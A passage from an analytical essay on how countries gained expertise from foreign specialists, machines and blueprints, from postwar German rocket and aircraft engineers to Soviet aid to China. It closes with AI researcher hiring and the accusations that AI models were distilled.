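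France also had another rocket at the time, which a French company had developed without the Germans at Vernon. Jean-Jacques Barré, an army engineer, had begun working on liquid-fuelled rockets before the war and continued in secret under the German occupation. He launched two of his Eole missiles in November 1952, and both lost their tail fins near the speed of sound. His team of about fifteen people knew too little about aerodynamics at such speeds, which engineers at Peenemünde had studied in wind tunnels for years. The comparison favours the German experts, though Barré had only two launches before the army gave up on him.

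The engineers at Vernon later built pressure-fed engines of up to 35 tonnes' thrust. One of them powered the first stage of Diamant, the rocket that made France the third country to launch its own satellite, on 26 November 1965. Bigger rockets needed pumps, and in about 1965 the engineers began a turbopump engine whose first version had a thrust of 190 kilonewtons (about 19 tonnes), according to *Viking engine*, a page by the German aerospace centre, DLR. That was less than the V-2 engine had produced in 1942. By 1971 the engine, by then called Viking, had reached 55 tonnes.

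Four Viking engines powered the first stage of Ariane, the European launcher that first flew in December 1979. Bringer, who had worked on the engine's turbopump, retired in 1976. Deuker puts the total number of Vikings at more than 1,250, most of which the factory built after Bringer left. In the 1970s the laboratory at Vernon, which had itself learned from foreign engineers, taught engineers from India's space agency who worked there, and India later made its own version of the engine.

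Aerovfr's *Quand la France recrutait des scientifiques nazis…* (2025) says that the Germans helped France make up five to ten years in fields such as space flight, which seems too high for the satellite. Varnoteaux's *Comment la France est devenue une puissance spatiale* (2024) describes nearly a hundred French rocket programmes in the 1950s, run by aircraft companies, state laboratories and all three armed services, with a shared test range in Algeria. Diamant came from a company that the government founded in 1959 to build nuclear missiles. The company's engineers realised that they could reach orbit cheaply by adding a third stage to one of their test rockets. Diamant's second stage burned solid fuel, which was not Vernon's speciality.

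The Germans may have saved France several years on large liquid-fuelled engines. They probably saved less time on the first satellite, whose date depended mainly on when Charles de Gaulle's government decided to pay for missiles. However, Varnoteaux thinks Véronique's success in March 1959 helped persuade the government.

German help was at least as important in jet engines. Hermann Oestrich and a team of about 120, mostly from BMW, developed the Atar engine for the French state. It later powered the Mirage III fighter, which France exported widely.

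### Why Britain kept so few

Britain had working V-2s and the people to fire them before France had either. In October 1945, the British Army launched three from Cuxhaven, on the North Sea coast, in an exercise called Backfire. Several hundred Germans took part, including soldiers who had fired the missile in the war. The British recorded the whole procedure, from testing the parts to launch, and then let most of the Germans go. Probably no more than a few dozen German rocket specialists went on to work in Britain.

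Britain's terms made it less attractive to German recruits. A German physicist who worked for France said the British would not let recruits bring their families, and some recruits could travel no more than ten kilometres from their base. Britain also had less need of them. It was ahead of Germany in some kinds of jet engine and planned to deliver its atomic bombs by aircraft, so it had no large missile for them to design. British officials assigned some Germans to the Commonwealth instead, 44 to Australia and 24 to India, though it is unclear whether all arrived.

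When Britain did want a long-range missile, in the mid-1950s, it bought help from America. Rolls-Royce made the engines for the missile, Blue Streak, under licence from North American, which had developed its engines from its study of the V-2 engine. The government cancelled Blue Streak as a weapon in 1960. A smaller British rocket, Black Arrow, put a satellite into orbit in October 1971, three months after the government announced the end of the programme.

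Britain reached orbit six years after France without keeping a large German team. This shows that a country can reach orbit without one if it has a strong aircraft industry and an ally willing to sell it designs. It is weaker evidence that German knowledge was unnecessary, because some of it came with the American licence. Britain gave up its launcher because ministers did not want to keep paying for it, and more German engineers would not have changed that.

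### Kurt Tank's two fighters

Kurt Tank, who designed the Fw 190, one of Germany's best wartime fighters, moved to Argentina in 1947. About sixty colleagues joined him at the state aircraft factory in Córdoba. Argentina had money from wartime food exports, and its president, Juan Perón, wanted a modern industry. The factory had built aircraft since the 1920s and had just flown a jet designed by a Frenchman, Émile Dewoitine.

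Tank's team turned an unfinished wartime design into the Pulqui II, a swept-wing fighter with a Rolls-Royce engine. It flew in June 1950, less than three years after the American F-86 and the Soviet MiG-15, which it resembled. This was quick for a country that had never designed a fighter of this class. But the team built only five aircraft, and crashes in 1951 and 1952 killed two pilots. The economy worsened, the factory was not ready for series production, and in 1955 a coup removed Perón. Tank's group broke up, and Argentina later bought used F-86s from the United States.

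The factory kept some of what it had learned. Paul Klages, a member of Tank's team, had designed a twin-propeller transport that the factory produced in series, and Argentine engineers developed later aircraft from it. These aircraft suited the factory better than a jet fighter did.

Argentina also had trouble judging its experts. On Tank's recommendation, Perón hired Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, and built him a laboratory on an island in a Patagonian lake. In March 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Argentine physicists examined the work the next year and found no evidence of fusion. A country without its own specialists may not be able to tell a capable expert like Tank from one like Richter, so absorptive capacity matters even before the experts start work.

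In 1956 Tank went to Bangalore, where Hindustan Aircraft wanted a fighter that could fly at twice the speed of sound. Only 18 Germans worked there, fewer than a third of the number in Argentina. The company had designed its own trainer and was already building British jets under licence. Indian engineers did most of the detailed design of the new fighter, the HF-24 Marut, and the design office grew as they worked. They tested the shape with a full-size wooden glider before the prototype flew in June 1961.

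Tank had planned the Marut around two new British Orpheus engines, each giving about 3.7 tonnes of thrust with an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. Britain no longer wanted this version for its own aircraft, and the Indian government declined to pay about £3 million to finish it. The Marut had to use existing Orpheus engines with 2.2 tonnes of thrust each, about 40 per cent less, and could barely reach the speed of sound.

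India nevertheless built 147 Maruts, which attacked ground targets effectively in the 1971 war with Pakistan and served into the 1980s. Tank left in 1967, and Indian engineers completed a two-seat version without him. But the design office that India gained from the Marut then went decades without a new fighter to design. The next Indian-designed fighter, which had an American engine, did not fly until 2001.

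### Egypt's missiles

Egypt hired German-speaking engineers for both aircraft and missiles. Around 1960 President Gamal Abdel Nasser's government recruited a missile group whose leading members included Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke, who had both worked at Vernon. The group set up in a new factory outside Cairo. The missile programme probably employed a few dozen foreign specialists, and the aircraft and missile programmes together several hundred.

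The engineers in Egypt worked quickly. In July 1962 Egypt launched four missiles in front of journalists, and two days later it paraded others through Cairo. Nasser's government said the missiles could hit any target south of Beirut, which included all of Israel.

But the missiles had no adequate guidance system. For a missile that coasts most of the way, range is roughly proportional to the square of its speed when the engine stops:

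range ≈ speed² × sin(2 × launch angle) / gravity

An error of 1 per cent in speed changes the range by about 2 per cent, or 7 km over a distance of 350 km. A missile that inaccurate, with a conventional warhead, is useful only for frightening people in a city. Egypt had no industry for making gyroscopes and accelerometers and relied partly on Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist who kept his laboratory in Lörrach, West Germany.

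Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, started a campaign against the engineers. Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the programme in Munich, disappeared in September 1962. In November a letter bomb badly injured Pilz's secretary, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at the missile factory. A gunman shot at Kleinwächter in February 1963 and missed. The next month it became public that Swiss police had arrested an Israeli agent and an Austrian accomplice for threatening Goercke's daughter. The head of the Mossad resigned in the dispute that followed.

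West Germany then tried to draw the engineers away from Egypt more gently, by helping them find jobs at home. Most of the missile group had left by the end of 1965. The missile program faded, and the 1967 war ended it. It is hard to say how much the Israeli campaign contributed to this. The violence frightened people and may have delayed the guidance work, but Egypt had not solved that problem before the attacks began. Egypt was also fighting an expensive war in Yemen and could get weapons from the Soviet Union, which supplied it with Scud missiles in the early 1970s.

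The aircraft programme lasted a little longer. Willy Messerschmitt's team designed a light supersonic fighter, the HA-300, and Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian who had developed engines in the Soviet Union after the war, designed its engine. India hoped the same engine would rescue the Marut, and in 1967 began testing it on a Marut in Egypt. Egypt cancelled the HA-300 in 1969 after building three prototypes, which left India without the engine.

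### One set of experts, different results

The numbers for Britain and Egypt are approximate because the recruits came under several schemes. "Experts" includes Austrians.

| | Experts | What they found | How long they stayed | What they helped build | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (rockets) | about 75 from Peenemünde; over 120 at Vernon in all | V-2 parts, aircraft companies, French rocket engineers | from 1946; some left from 1951, others stayed for their whole careers | Véronique; engines for Diamant and Ariane | a permanent rocket-engine industry |
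| Britain (rockets) | several hundred for Backfire; a few dozen later | working V-2s, strong aircraft and engine companies | mostly weeks or months | three V-2 launches; some engine research | rocket research, but no launcher after 1971 |
| Argentina (fighters) | about 60 | an aircraft factory, imported engines | 1947 to 1955 | five Pulqui IIs | a factory making simpler aircraft |
| India (fighters) | 18 | a factory with some design experience, imported engines | 1956 to 1967 | 147 Maruts | a design office with no new fighter until 2001 |
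| Egypt (missiles) | probably a few dozen | new factories, hardly any suppliers | about 1960 to 1965 | test missiles without adequate guidance | very little |

The number of experts does not explain the results. India had the fewest and got 147 aircraft into service, while Argentina had three times as many and got five prototypes. Tank led both teams, so the difference is unlikely to come from his ability. Pilz and Goercke likewise worked in the French laboratory at Vernon, which later supplied Ariane, and then in an Egyptian programme that left almost nothing. These cases are more informative than comparisons between countries alone, because some of the people stay the same while the employer changes. They are still imperfect, because Tank had eight more years of experience when he arrived in India than when he arrived in Argentina. Egypt also wanted a weapon within a few years, whereas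 France let the Vernon laboratory spend the 1950s on a research rocket.

The teams in France, Argentina, India and Egypt each produced a prototype within about two to five years. Their later progress depended heavily on the parts they could not make themselves. Tank designed airframes but needed engines from elsewhere, and Pilz built rockets but lacked guidance systems. The team at Vernon avoided this problem by designing an engine without a turbopump, which French industry could make and the army could afford, and returned to pumps when it had more money and experience. A latecomer that hires experts in one component should check where the others will come from and whether a foreign government can cut off the supply.

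Lasting capability also required an employer that kept operating after a project failed. France cancelled both of Vernon's big missiles but kept the laboratory open, with its test stands and mixed teams. In Argentina and Egypt, the fighter and missile programmes depended on one ruler's ambitions and on money that ran out. India kept its factory but let too much time pass between projects, so engineers who had learned from Tank retired before they could design another fighter.

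The length of the experts' stay also seems important, though it may be partly a result of success. Bringer worked in France for about thirty years because there were always engines to design. If the government had closed Vernon in 1949, he would probably have left, and his short stay would now look like the reason the programme failed.

Five countries are enough to reject the simplest form of the rule. Egypt hired experienced rocket engineers and did not catch up, so experts are not sufficient. Britain reached orbit with few such engineers, so a large foreign team is not necessary, at least for a country with good engineers and an American licence. But five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Even if only steady money, a source for the hardest component, local engineers, time, and freedom from foreign interference counted, and each was either present or absent, there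 would be 32 possible combinations, and five countries can cover at most five of them.

The five countries are not a random sample either. Spain, Brazil, Canada and Australia also took in German specialists, and historians have studied most of the smaller programmes much less than the American and Soviet ones. Programmes that never produced a prototype are the easiest to overlook, so the true record of hiring experts may be worse than the table suggests. The table also includes no country that received the machines and drawings but not the people, so it cannot show whether experts help a latecomer more than equipment does.

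## Machines without training: Soviet aid to China and later measurements, 1950 to 2026

In the 1950s the Soviet Union supplied China with missiles, steel plants and much else, and sent specialists to teach the Chinese how to use them. After the two governments fell out, Moscow recalled its specialists in the summer of 1960. By then some Chinese factories had received both machines and specialists, some had only the machines, and some had neither, so the three groups can be compared. None of the countries that hired German weapons engineers offers such a comparison.

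### Qian Xuesen and the R-2

China's missile programme started with an expert whom the United States had tried to keep. Qian Xuesen earned his doctorate at Caltech and worked at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany with von Kármán and questioned von Braun. In 1950 American officials accused him of Communist sympathies, took away his security clearance and stopped him from leaving the country. They let him go to China in 1955. These measures delayed him by five years but also deprived the United States of his work.

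Qian understood aerodynamics and knew how an American rocket laboratory operated. But the rockets he had worked on at Caltech were far smaller than the V-2, and he had never put a large missile into production. In September 1957 he led a delegation to Moscow to ask for help. The minutes of one meeting, *Protocol No. 1 of the Joint Meeting* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1957), show how little he had to work with. His institute had 541 staff, about 400 of whom had left university that year or the year before. It had no large wind tunnel, and the small one it had ordered from East Germany had a test section smaller than a playing card. The engine test stands were still plans, and the test range would not be ready until 1961. But eight Chinese colleges were turning out more than 5,500 specialists a year in aviation, weapons and communications.

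The delegation wanted a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead 1,000 km, to reach Japan or the Philippines. Wang Yi of the Chinese general staff said that China would not match its enemies' aircraft and ships for another fifty years but might overtake them in missiles in three to fifteen. He asked the Soviets to help develop such a missile or, failing that, to provide a nearly finished design, with the equipment and specialists to complete it. The Soviets offered Korolev's R-2, an enlarged successor to the R-1 with a range of about 600 km.

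Two weeks later the Soviet deputy minister Domrachev quoted prices, which appear in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting of the Ministry of Defense Industry with Representatives* (1957). One R-2 without ground equipment cost 533,000 roubles, and the drawings and production documents cost 3 million. Plans for two research institutes, one for missiles and one for guidance, cost 17.5 million roubles, as much as 33 missiles. Domrachev explained that the 3 million covered the paper and the labour of putting it in order, so the prices are a poor guide to what each item was worth to China. But he insisted that China would have no rockets unless it built both institutes. Qian's side wanted the institutes to work on pilotless aircraft too, because China could not afford more institutes, but Domrachev advised against it.

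The two governments signed the agreement on 15 October 1957. It also promised China a prototype atomic bomb, according to the Cold War International History Project's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. Two R-2s went to China in January 1958, and Soviet instructors taught Chinese crews and engineers. The Soviet government cancelled the agreement in June 1959 without having delivered the bomb, and the last advisers left in August 1960. On 5 November China launched its own copy of the R-2, later called the DF-1. The Federation of American Scientists' fact sheet *DF-1* (1998) describes the R-2 as essentially a modified V-2, so a third country was now building rockets based on the German design.

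China took 37 months from the agreement to the flight of its copy. Soviet engineers took 28 months from the decree of May 1946 to the first test of the R-1, which also served as training for their industry. China's pace was fast for a country with far fewer factories, especially during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009) describes how the campaign disrupted the Chinese Academy of Sciences' orderly plan for a satellite.

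Changing the design proved harder than copying it. The DF-2, a larger missile that Chinese engineers designed themselves, failed on its first flight in March 1962. They found that its long body had flexed and disturbed the control system, and that the engine was not strong enough to withstand its increased thrust. They had no foreign specialists to consult, whereas Soviet engineers had consulted Magnus and Hoch in 1947. They reduced the thrust and did much more testing on the ground, and the DF-2 flew successfully in June 1964. A few Soviet advisers might have shortened the delay, though the engineers would then have had less practice at finding faults on their own.

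The missiles, the drawings, the instructors and Qian each helped China in a different way. Crews could practise on the missiles, and factories could measure the missiles' parts. The drawings showed the factories what to make, and the instructors could explain why a part had failed inspection. Qian probably contributed most by deciding what to ask for and organising the people who used it. *Qian Xuesen Laid Foundation For Space Rise in China* quotes his biographer Iris Chang, who credits him with a management structure that helped experts at different levels communicate. After 1960, the young Chinese engineers did the work. A three-stage rocket based on one of their later missiles put China's first satellite into orbit in April 1970.

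Soviet aid as a whole probably brought forward China's first ballistic missile by at least five years, given the state of Qian's institute in 1957. This is a judgement, and nobody can say how many of those years to credit to the missiles, the drawings or the instructors, because China received all three within a short time. Kulacki and Lewis also warn that political authorities vet Chinese histories of the programme, and after 1960 those authorities had strong reasons to play down Soviet help.

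### Three kinds of steel plant

The records of China's steel industry allow a much better measurement. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026), a manuscript for the *Review of Economic Studies*, follows 304 steel plants from 1949 to 2000. The plants belonged to the 156 Projects, a programme to build copies of Soviet factories in China at a cost of about 45 percent of the country's 1949 GDP. Each plant was due to get Soviet machinery with blueprints, and then Soviet specialists for about three years. The specialists taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and production methods. They taught supervisors planning and quality control, and showed technicians how to run the machines.

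Hardly anything arrived on time. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China. Some of the machinery was so new that the specialists had to learn to use it themselves, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Meanwhile the plants started work with old Chinese equipment. When the Soviet government withdrew its specialists in July 1960, 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

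Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were supposed to copy the same works in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The specialists arrived in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they could move on to Tangshan. Gardner Clark, an American expert on the industry, visited all three in the early 1960s. He found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan the workers had the same modern equipment but were copying Soviet products "without thinking", and much of their output was scrap. Taiyuan was still using equipment that reminded him of the 1930s.

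To measure these differences across all the plants, Giorcelli and Li estimate an equation of this form:

log output = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + γ × training

"Machines" and "training" each equal 1 for a plant that received them and 0 for one that didn't. The plant effect removes lasting differences between plants, and the year effect removes changes common to all plants in a given year. The study estimates β and γ separately for each year before and after the transfer. β is the gain from machines compared with plants that got neither, and γ is the further gain from adding training to machines.

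| Difference in steel output | After 2 years | After 7 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only, compared with neither | no significant gain | +12% | gain about gone | no significant gain |
| Machines and training, compared with machines only | +8% | growing | +19% | +49% |

Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials, changed in much the same way. The plants that received training did not employ more people or use more coke and iron.

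Some of the trained plants' advantage came from simple routines. Soviet specialists showed workers how to sample molten metal so that a chemical check took two minutes instead of fifty, which let them correct a batch while still making it. Trained plants also did more preventive maintenance, and their machines broke down less often.

By the late 1960s the Soviet machines were out of date, and the training became more valuable. Trained plants were much more likely to adopt two newer methods, blowing oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon and casting steel continuously instead of in separate moulds. They also had research laboratories and ran schools for technicians. When China opened to foreign trade after 1978, the trained plants bought about 17 percent less Western replacement machinery than the machines-only plants and exported about 34 percent more steel to the West. Their suppliers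 and customers also produced about 20 percent more than firms linked to machines-only plants.

### How far to trust the steel results

The comparison is valid only if the delays were unrelated to how promising each plant was. Giorcelli and Li present good evidence that they were. Before the transfers, the three groups of plants had similar planned delivery dates, output and staff, and their output had moved in parallel for five years. Officials would also have found it hard to favour the best plants, because each set of machines, specialists and translators was meant for a copy of one particular Soviet factory. The results also hold when the study leaves out Manchuria, where Japanese companies had built steelworks before the war.

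But the delays were not randomly assigned. A plant had to receive its machines fairly early for the specialists to finish before July 1960, so the trained plants may have had a head start even though the planned dates were similar. The 304 plants also belonged to only 20 industrial clusters, and one fire or one late team could affect several plants at once. Giorcelli and Li allow for this in their margins of error, but there were far fewer independent accidents than plants.

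Training alone may not explain the gap between the plants that received only machines and those that also received training. When the Soviet specialists left China, they took the relevant materials with them, so missing documents could account for some of the gap. Until 1978, the machines-only plants also had almost no way to hire foreign consultants or buy Western equipment. In an open economy, a company can usually pay someone to explain machines it doesn't understand, so a lack of training would probably do less damage.

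The data come from a command economy in which managers had reason to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li answer that these were internal reports, and that the state-owned customers who received the steel could check the quantities. That is reasonable, but some of the figures are odd. The manuscript gives average output before the transfer as about 602 million tons a plant, more than the whole world produced at the time. This is presumably a mistake in the unit, which would not change the percentages. Output also varied surprisingly little among plants copying 14 different Soviet factories, with a standard deviation of only about 3 percent of the average. Giorcelli and Li attribute the similarity to the old Chinese equipment that all the plants were using.

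In a study that Giorcelli and Li discuss, Heblich and colleagues found that counties with 156 Projects had lost their lead over similar counties by 2010 because they had specialised too narrowly and innovated less. Both results can be right, since trained plants could stay ahead of untrained ones while the towns around them did worse than towns that had never depended on a steelworks.

### North American loggers in Soviet Karelia

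The Soviet Union had itself learned from foreigners twenty years before it taught China. Between 1931 and 1933 it recruited more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish descent to work in Karelia, a forested region on the Finnish border where many people spoke Finnish or a closely related language. Markevich and Santavirta (2025), in *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development*, compared wood-processing enterprises near the immigrants' settlements with similar enterprises elsewhere, mostly in a neighbouring region that received none of these immigrants.

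Output per worker rose by about 60 percent more in the enterprises near the settlements. The gain lasted at least until 1938, by which time many of the immigrants had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges. By the end of 1935, the immigrants had trained about 500 junior forestry managers in courses with 200 hours of theory and 600 hours of practice.

The immigrants also brought trucks, tractors, saws and thousands of Canadian axes, and many put their savings into a fund that bought Western machinery. Markevich and Santavirta therefore say they cannot separate the effect of the people from that of the equipment. When they adjust for each enterprise's capital per worker, the estimated gain falls only from 62 to 53 percent, which suggests that the equipment was not the main cause. But better hand tools, such as the axes, may hardly show up in an enterprise's accounts. Before the immigrants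 came, Karelia had a few tractors but could make little use of them because it lacked drivers and mechanics.

The gains were larger where local people had more education and where they shared a language with the immigrants. This is direct evidence for absorptive capacity, which the histories of the rocket programmes can only suggest. The main weakness is that records for 1929 to 1931 are missing, so nobody can check whether the two groups of enterprises were already diverging just before most of the immigrants arrived.

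### Émigré chemists and wartime research money

American industry already had modern laboratories in the 1930s, so the arrival of foreign scientists shows what experts add when equipment is not the problem. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traces 26 dismissed chemists who later worked in the United States. It compares 60 classes of patents in which these émigrés were active with 106 in which only other German chemists were active.

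After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' fields. This figure would be too high if the émigrés had picked fields that were about to grow, and too low if American antisemitism had kept them out of the best ones. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been thinking about prospects in America, and found an increase of 71 percent. The estimates fall most when the study accounts for each field's own trend before 1933.

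Most of the increase came from newcomers to these fields, the majority of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors in the fields did not become more productive. The increase peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, as the émigrés' collaborators, and their collaborators in turn, took out patents. A government that judged the émigrés by their own output in the first five years would have missed nearly all of the increase.

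But the effect seems too large for so few people. According to the Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, a summary of the published paper, the émigrés' fields gained at least 75 patents per class each year. Over 60 classes, that is about 4,500 a year, or fewer if some patents belong to several classes. Only 13 of the émigrés held US patents, and they had 157 in all between 1920 and 1970. Moser and colleagues say that these professors were a small part of the migration, and that the gains in their fields probably also reflect the work of many younger refugees.

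Wartime research funding is another explanation for the growth of American invention after the war. Between 1940 and 1945 the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money, in fields including radar, early computing, medicine and rockets. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) examines combinations of a county and a technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. The most heavily funded combinations and those without contracts had followed parallel trends in patenting before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year.

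The effect kept growing long after the agency closed, and Gross and Sampat find that it did not depend on later government money. Companies moved in, new ones started up, and inventors learned from others nearby. The émigrés' fields may have benefited from the same contracts, since most of the rise in patenting there came after 1940. Adding the contracts to the comparison of chemical fields would test this. If the émigrés' effect then shrank, wartime money would explain part of it. The same caution applies to Paperclip, because German engineers joined American electronics and rocketry just after the government had spent heavily on both.

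### Whether experts replace machines or make them worth more

The steel plants that got the machines without the teachers benefited only temporarily. But steel differed from rockets in several ways that favoured the teachers.

The Soviet specialists went to China to teach and spent up to three years inside the plants that needed them, whereas the Germans were isolated on Gorodomlya. Experts pass on less when their employer distrusts them, so a country that takes experts by force should probably expect less than the 19 percent gain after 20 years.

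Steel was also a civilian industry whose customers could reject bad batches, so each improvement in quality control was useful thousands of times. A missile programme builds far fewer units, and a minister can cancel it however well the engineers have learned. Although some of the furnaces were new, the specialists were teaching an established technology they knew how to run. Nobody in von Braun's or Gröttrup's team had ever built an intercontinental missile. They could teach what they knew of the V-2, but beyond that they had to do research like everyone else.

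The steel results can't be converted into years saved either. Output at the plants that received neither machines nor training stayed mostly flat, so there is no date by which they would have caught up on their own.

Two things are complements if having one raises the value of the other. For machines and training, this means:

gain from training with new machines > gain from training with old machines

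Giorcelli and Li measured how much training added in plants that had Soviet machines. Measuring how much it added without them would require plants that got Soviet teachers but kept their old Chinese equipment, and there were none. Their results are therefore consistent with machines and training being complements but don't prove it, because good teachers might have helped a plant like Taiyuan just as much.

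The rocket programmes offer some evidence about the right side of the inequality. Gröttrup's team on the island and the engineers in Egypt both achieved little without an industry to supply them, which suggests that the inequality holds at least for complicated products.

Machines do not always require foreign experts, though, because the recipient's own staff can sometimes supply the know-how. North American Aviation's own engineers, for example, did most of the work of improving on the V-2 engine. Foreign experts may therefore be most useful to countries with a moderate level of local skill. In Karelia they achieved less where local people had little education, and Harrison's argument about the Soviet rocket programme implies that they also add less where local engineers are already good. China in the 1950s was probably close to the best case, because it had thousands of new graduates each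 year but very few people who had ever run a modern plant.

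## Hiring AI researchers and copying AI systems, 2025 and 2026

When the Soviet specialists left China in 1960, they took most of their know-how with them. Much of an AI company's know-how is also in its employees' heads, but some of it is now in the company's models, which a computer can copy.

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well and can carry out tasks. The weights of even a very large model fit on one big hard drive. Whoever has them can run as many copies of the model as their computing hardware allows, whereas the Soviet Union could not copy a German engineer such as Helmut Gröttrup.

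### Four ways to gain AI expertise

A company or country that is behind in AI can hire researchers, obtain the weights of a good model, train its own model on the answers of a better one (distillation), or pay to use someone else's model over the internet.

| Route | What the latecomer gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring researchers | judgement, and knowledge of what failed elsewhere | the old employer's code, data and hardware, and most of the team |
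| Obtaining weights | a working system to run, alter and keep | the training data and methods, the next version, chips to run it on |
| Distillation | many examples of good answers | the better model itself, and whatever its answers don't show |
| Paid access | the use of a current model, with upgrades | control, since the seller can refuse service |

Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so obtaining weights does not always involve theft. Other companies keep the weights private and sell access to the models, which are called closed models. Someone with a model's weights, much like someone with a captured V-2, can use and examine the finished product but cannot see the failed experiments behind it.

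In distillation, the better model (the teacher) answers a large number of questions. The latecomer then adjusts the weights of its own model (the student) to make this quantity as small as possible:

training error = − average of log P(teacher's answer | question)

P is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer. As the error falls, the student's answers become more like the teacher's.

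When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also reported the results of training a much smaller model on R1's output. It took the smaller model from Alibaba and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's examples. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger starting models and more trial-and-error training, which need a lot of hardware.

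### Offers to researchers

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few people in senior roles could get packages of that size, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta, denied receiving such a bonus.

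Even without the disputed bonuses, Meta spent heavily on recruiting. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its new AI laboratory. In July Meta made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, the laboratory's chief scientist. At least two other recruits from OpenAI returned there within a month.

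Meta was an unusual latecomer because it had enormous amounts of computing hardware and many good engineers, but its latest models had disappointed. It could also download DeepSeek's weights and read DeepSeek's papers for free. Meta still paid a lot for researchers, which suggests its managers thought these people knew things that Meta couldn't learn from a published model. The high pay doesn't show that the managers were right, and some of it may have been meant to keep researchers from working for rivals such as OpenAI. Unlike the German engineers in 1945, who had few possible employers, the AI researchers could choose among several rich companies, so they received much of the benefit of their moves themselves.

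An earlier case shows that researchers who leave can help their new employer without seriously harming the old one. In 2023 two researchers who had worked on Meta's first Llama model helped found Mistral in Paris, and the company released a good small model within about six months. Meta still released Llama 2 that summer, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis calls the first open model to approach the frontier.

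### Moves between America and China

Some senior researchers have moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google early in 2025 to lead basic research at the AI laboratory of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yao Shunyu had worked at OpenAI on AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. He joined Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

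Nobody has published a measurement of how much time recruited AI researchers saved their new employers. DeepSeek's staffing suggests that a Chinese laboratory can do a great deal without them. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. As in Harrison's account of Soviet rocketry, good local engineers seem to have reduced the need for outsiders. But a few returnees can teach many colleagues, as the émigré chemists taught their American collaborators, so a headcount may understate how much expertise came from abroad.

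DeepSeek also seems to have worried about losing people. According to press reports in March 2025, it restricted some employees' foreign travel, and its parent company held their passports. In 1950 the American government had similarly tried to keep Qian Xuesen from leaving the country.

### Accusations of distillation

The most detailed accusation came in February 2026 from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

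According to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek on reasoning. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its own small models, so Claude's answers could have been only a modest part of what it learned from. MiniMax's total is large enough to matter a good deal. However, these counts only measure how much the companies took from Claude. To find out how much the three models improved as a result, someone would have to train them again without Claude's answers.

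A year earlier, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-generated text. Their answer came before Anthropic's accusation and does not settle it.

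Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that leading companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects that the Chinese companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The question is hard to answer because every developer trains on text that includes other models' output.

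The accusations continued through the year. ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) mentions an October report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Buying access through Microsoft

ByteDance openly buys access to American models through Microsoft. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies, but Microsoft has the right to resell OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and does not apply the same restrictions. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 ByteDance was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on these models. In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported talks about roughly $500 million more.

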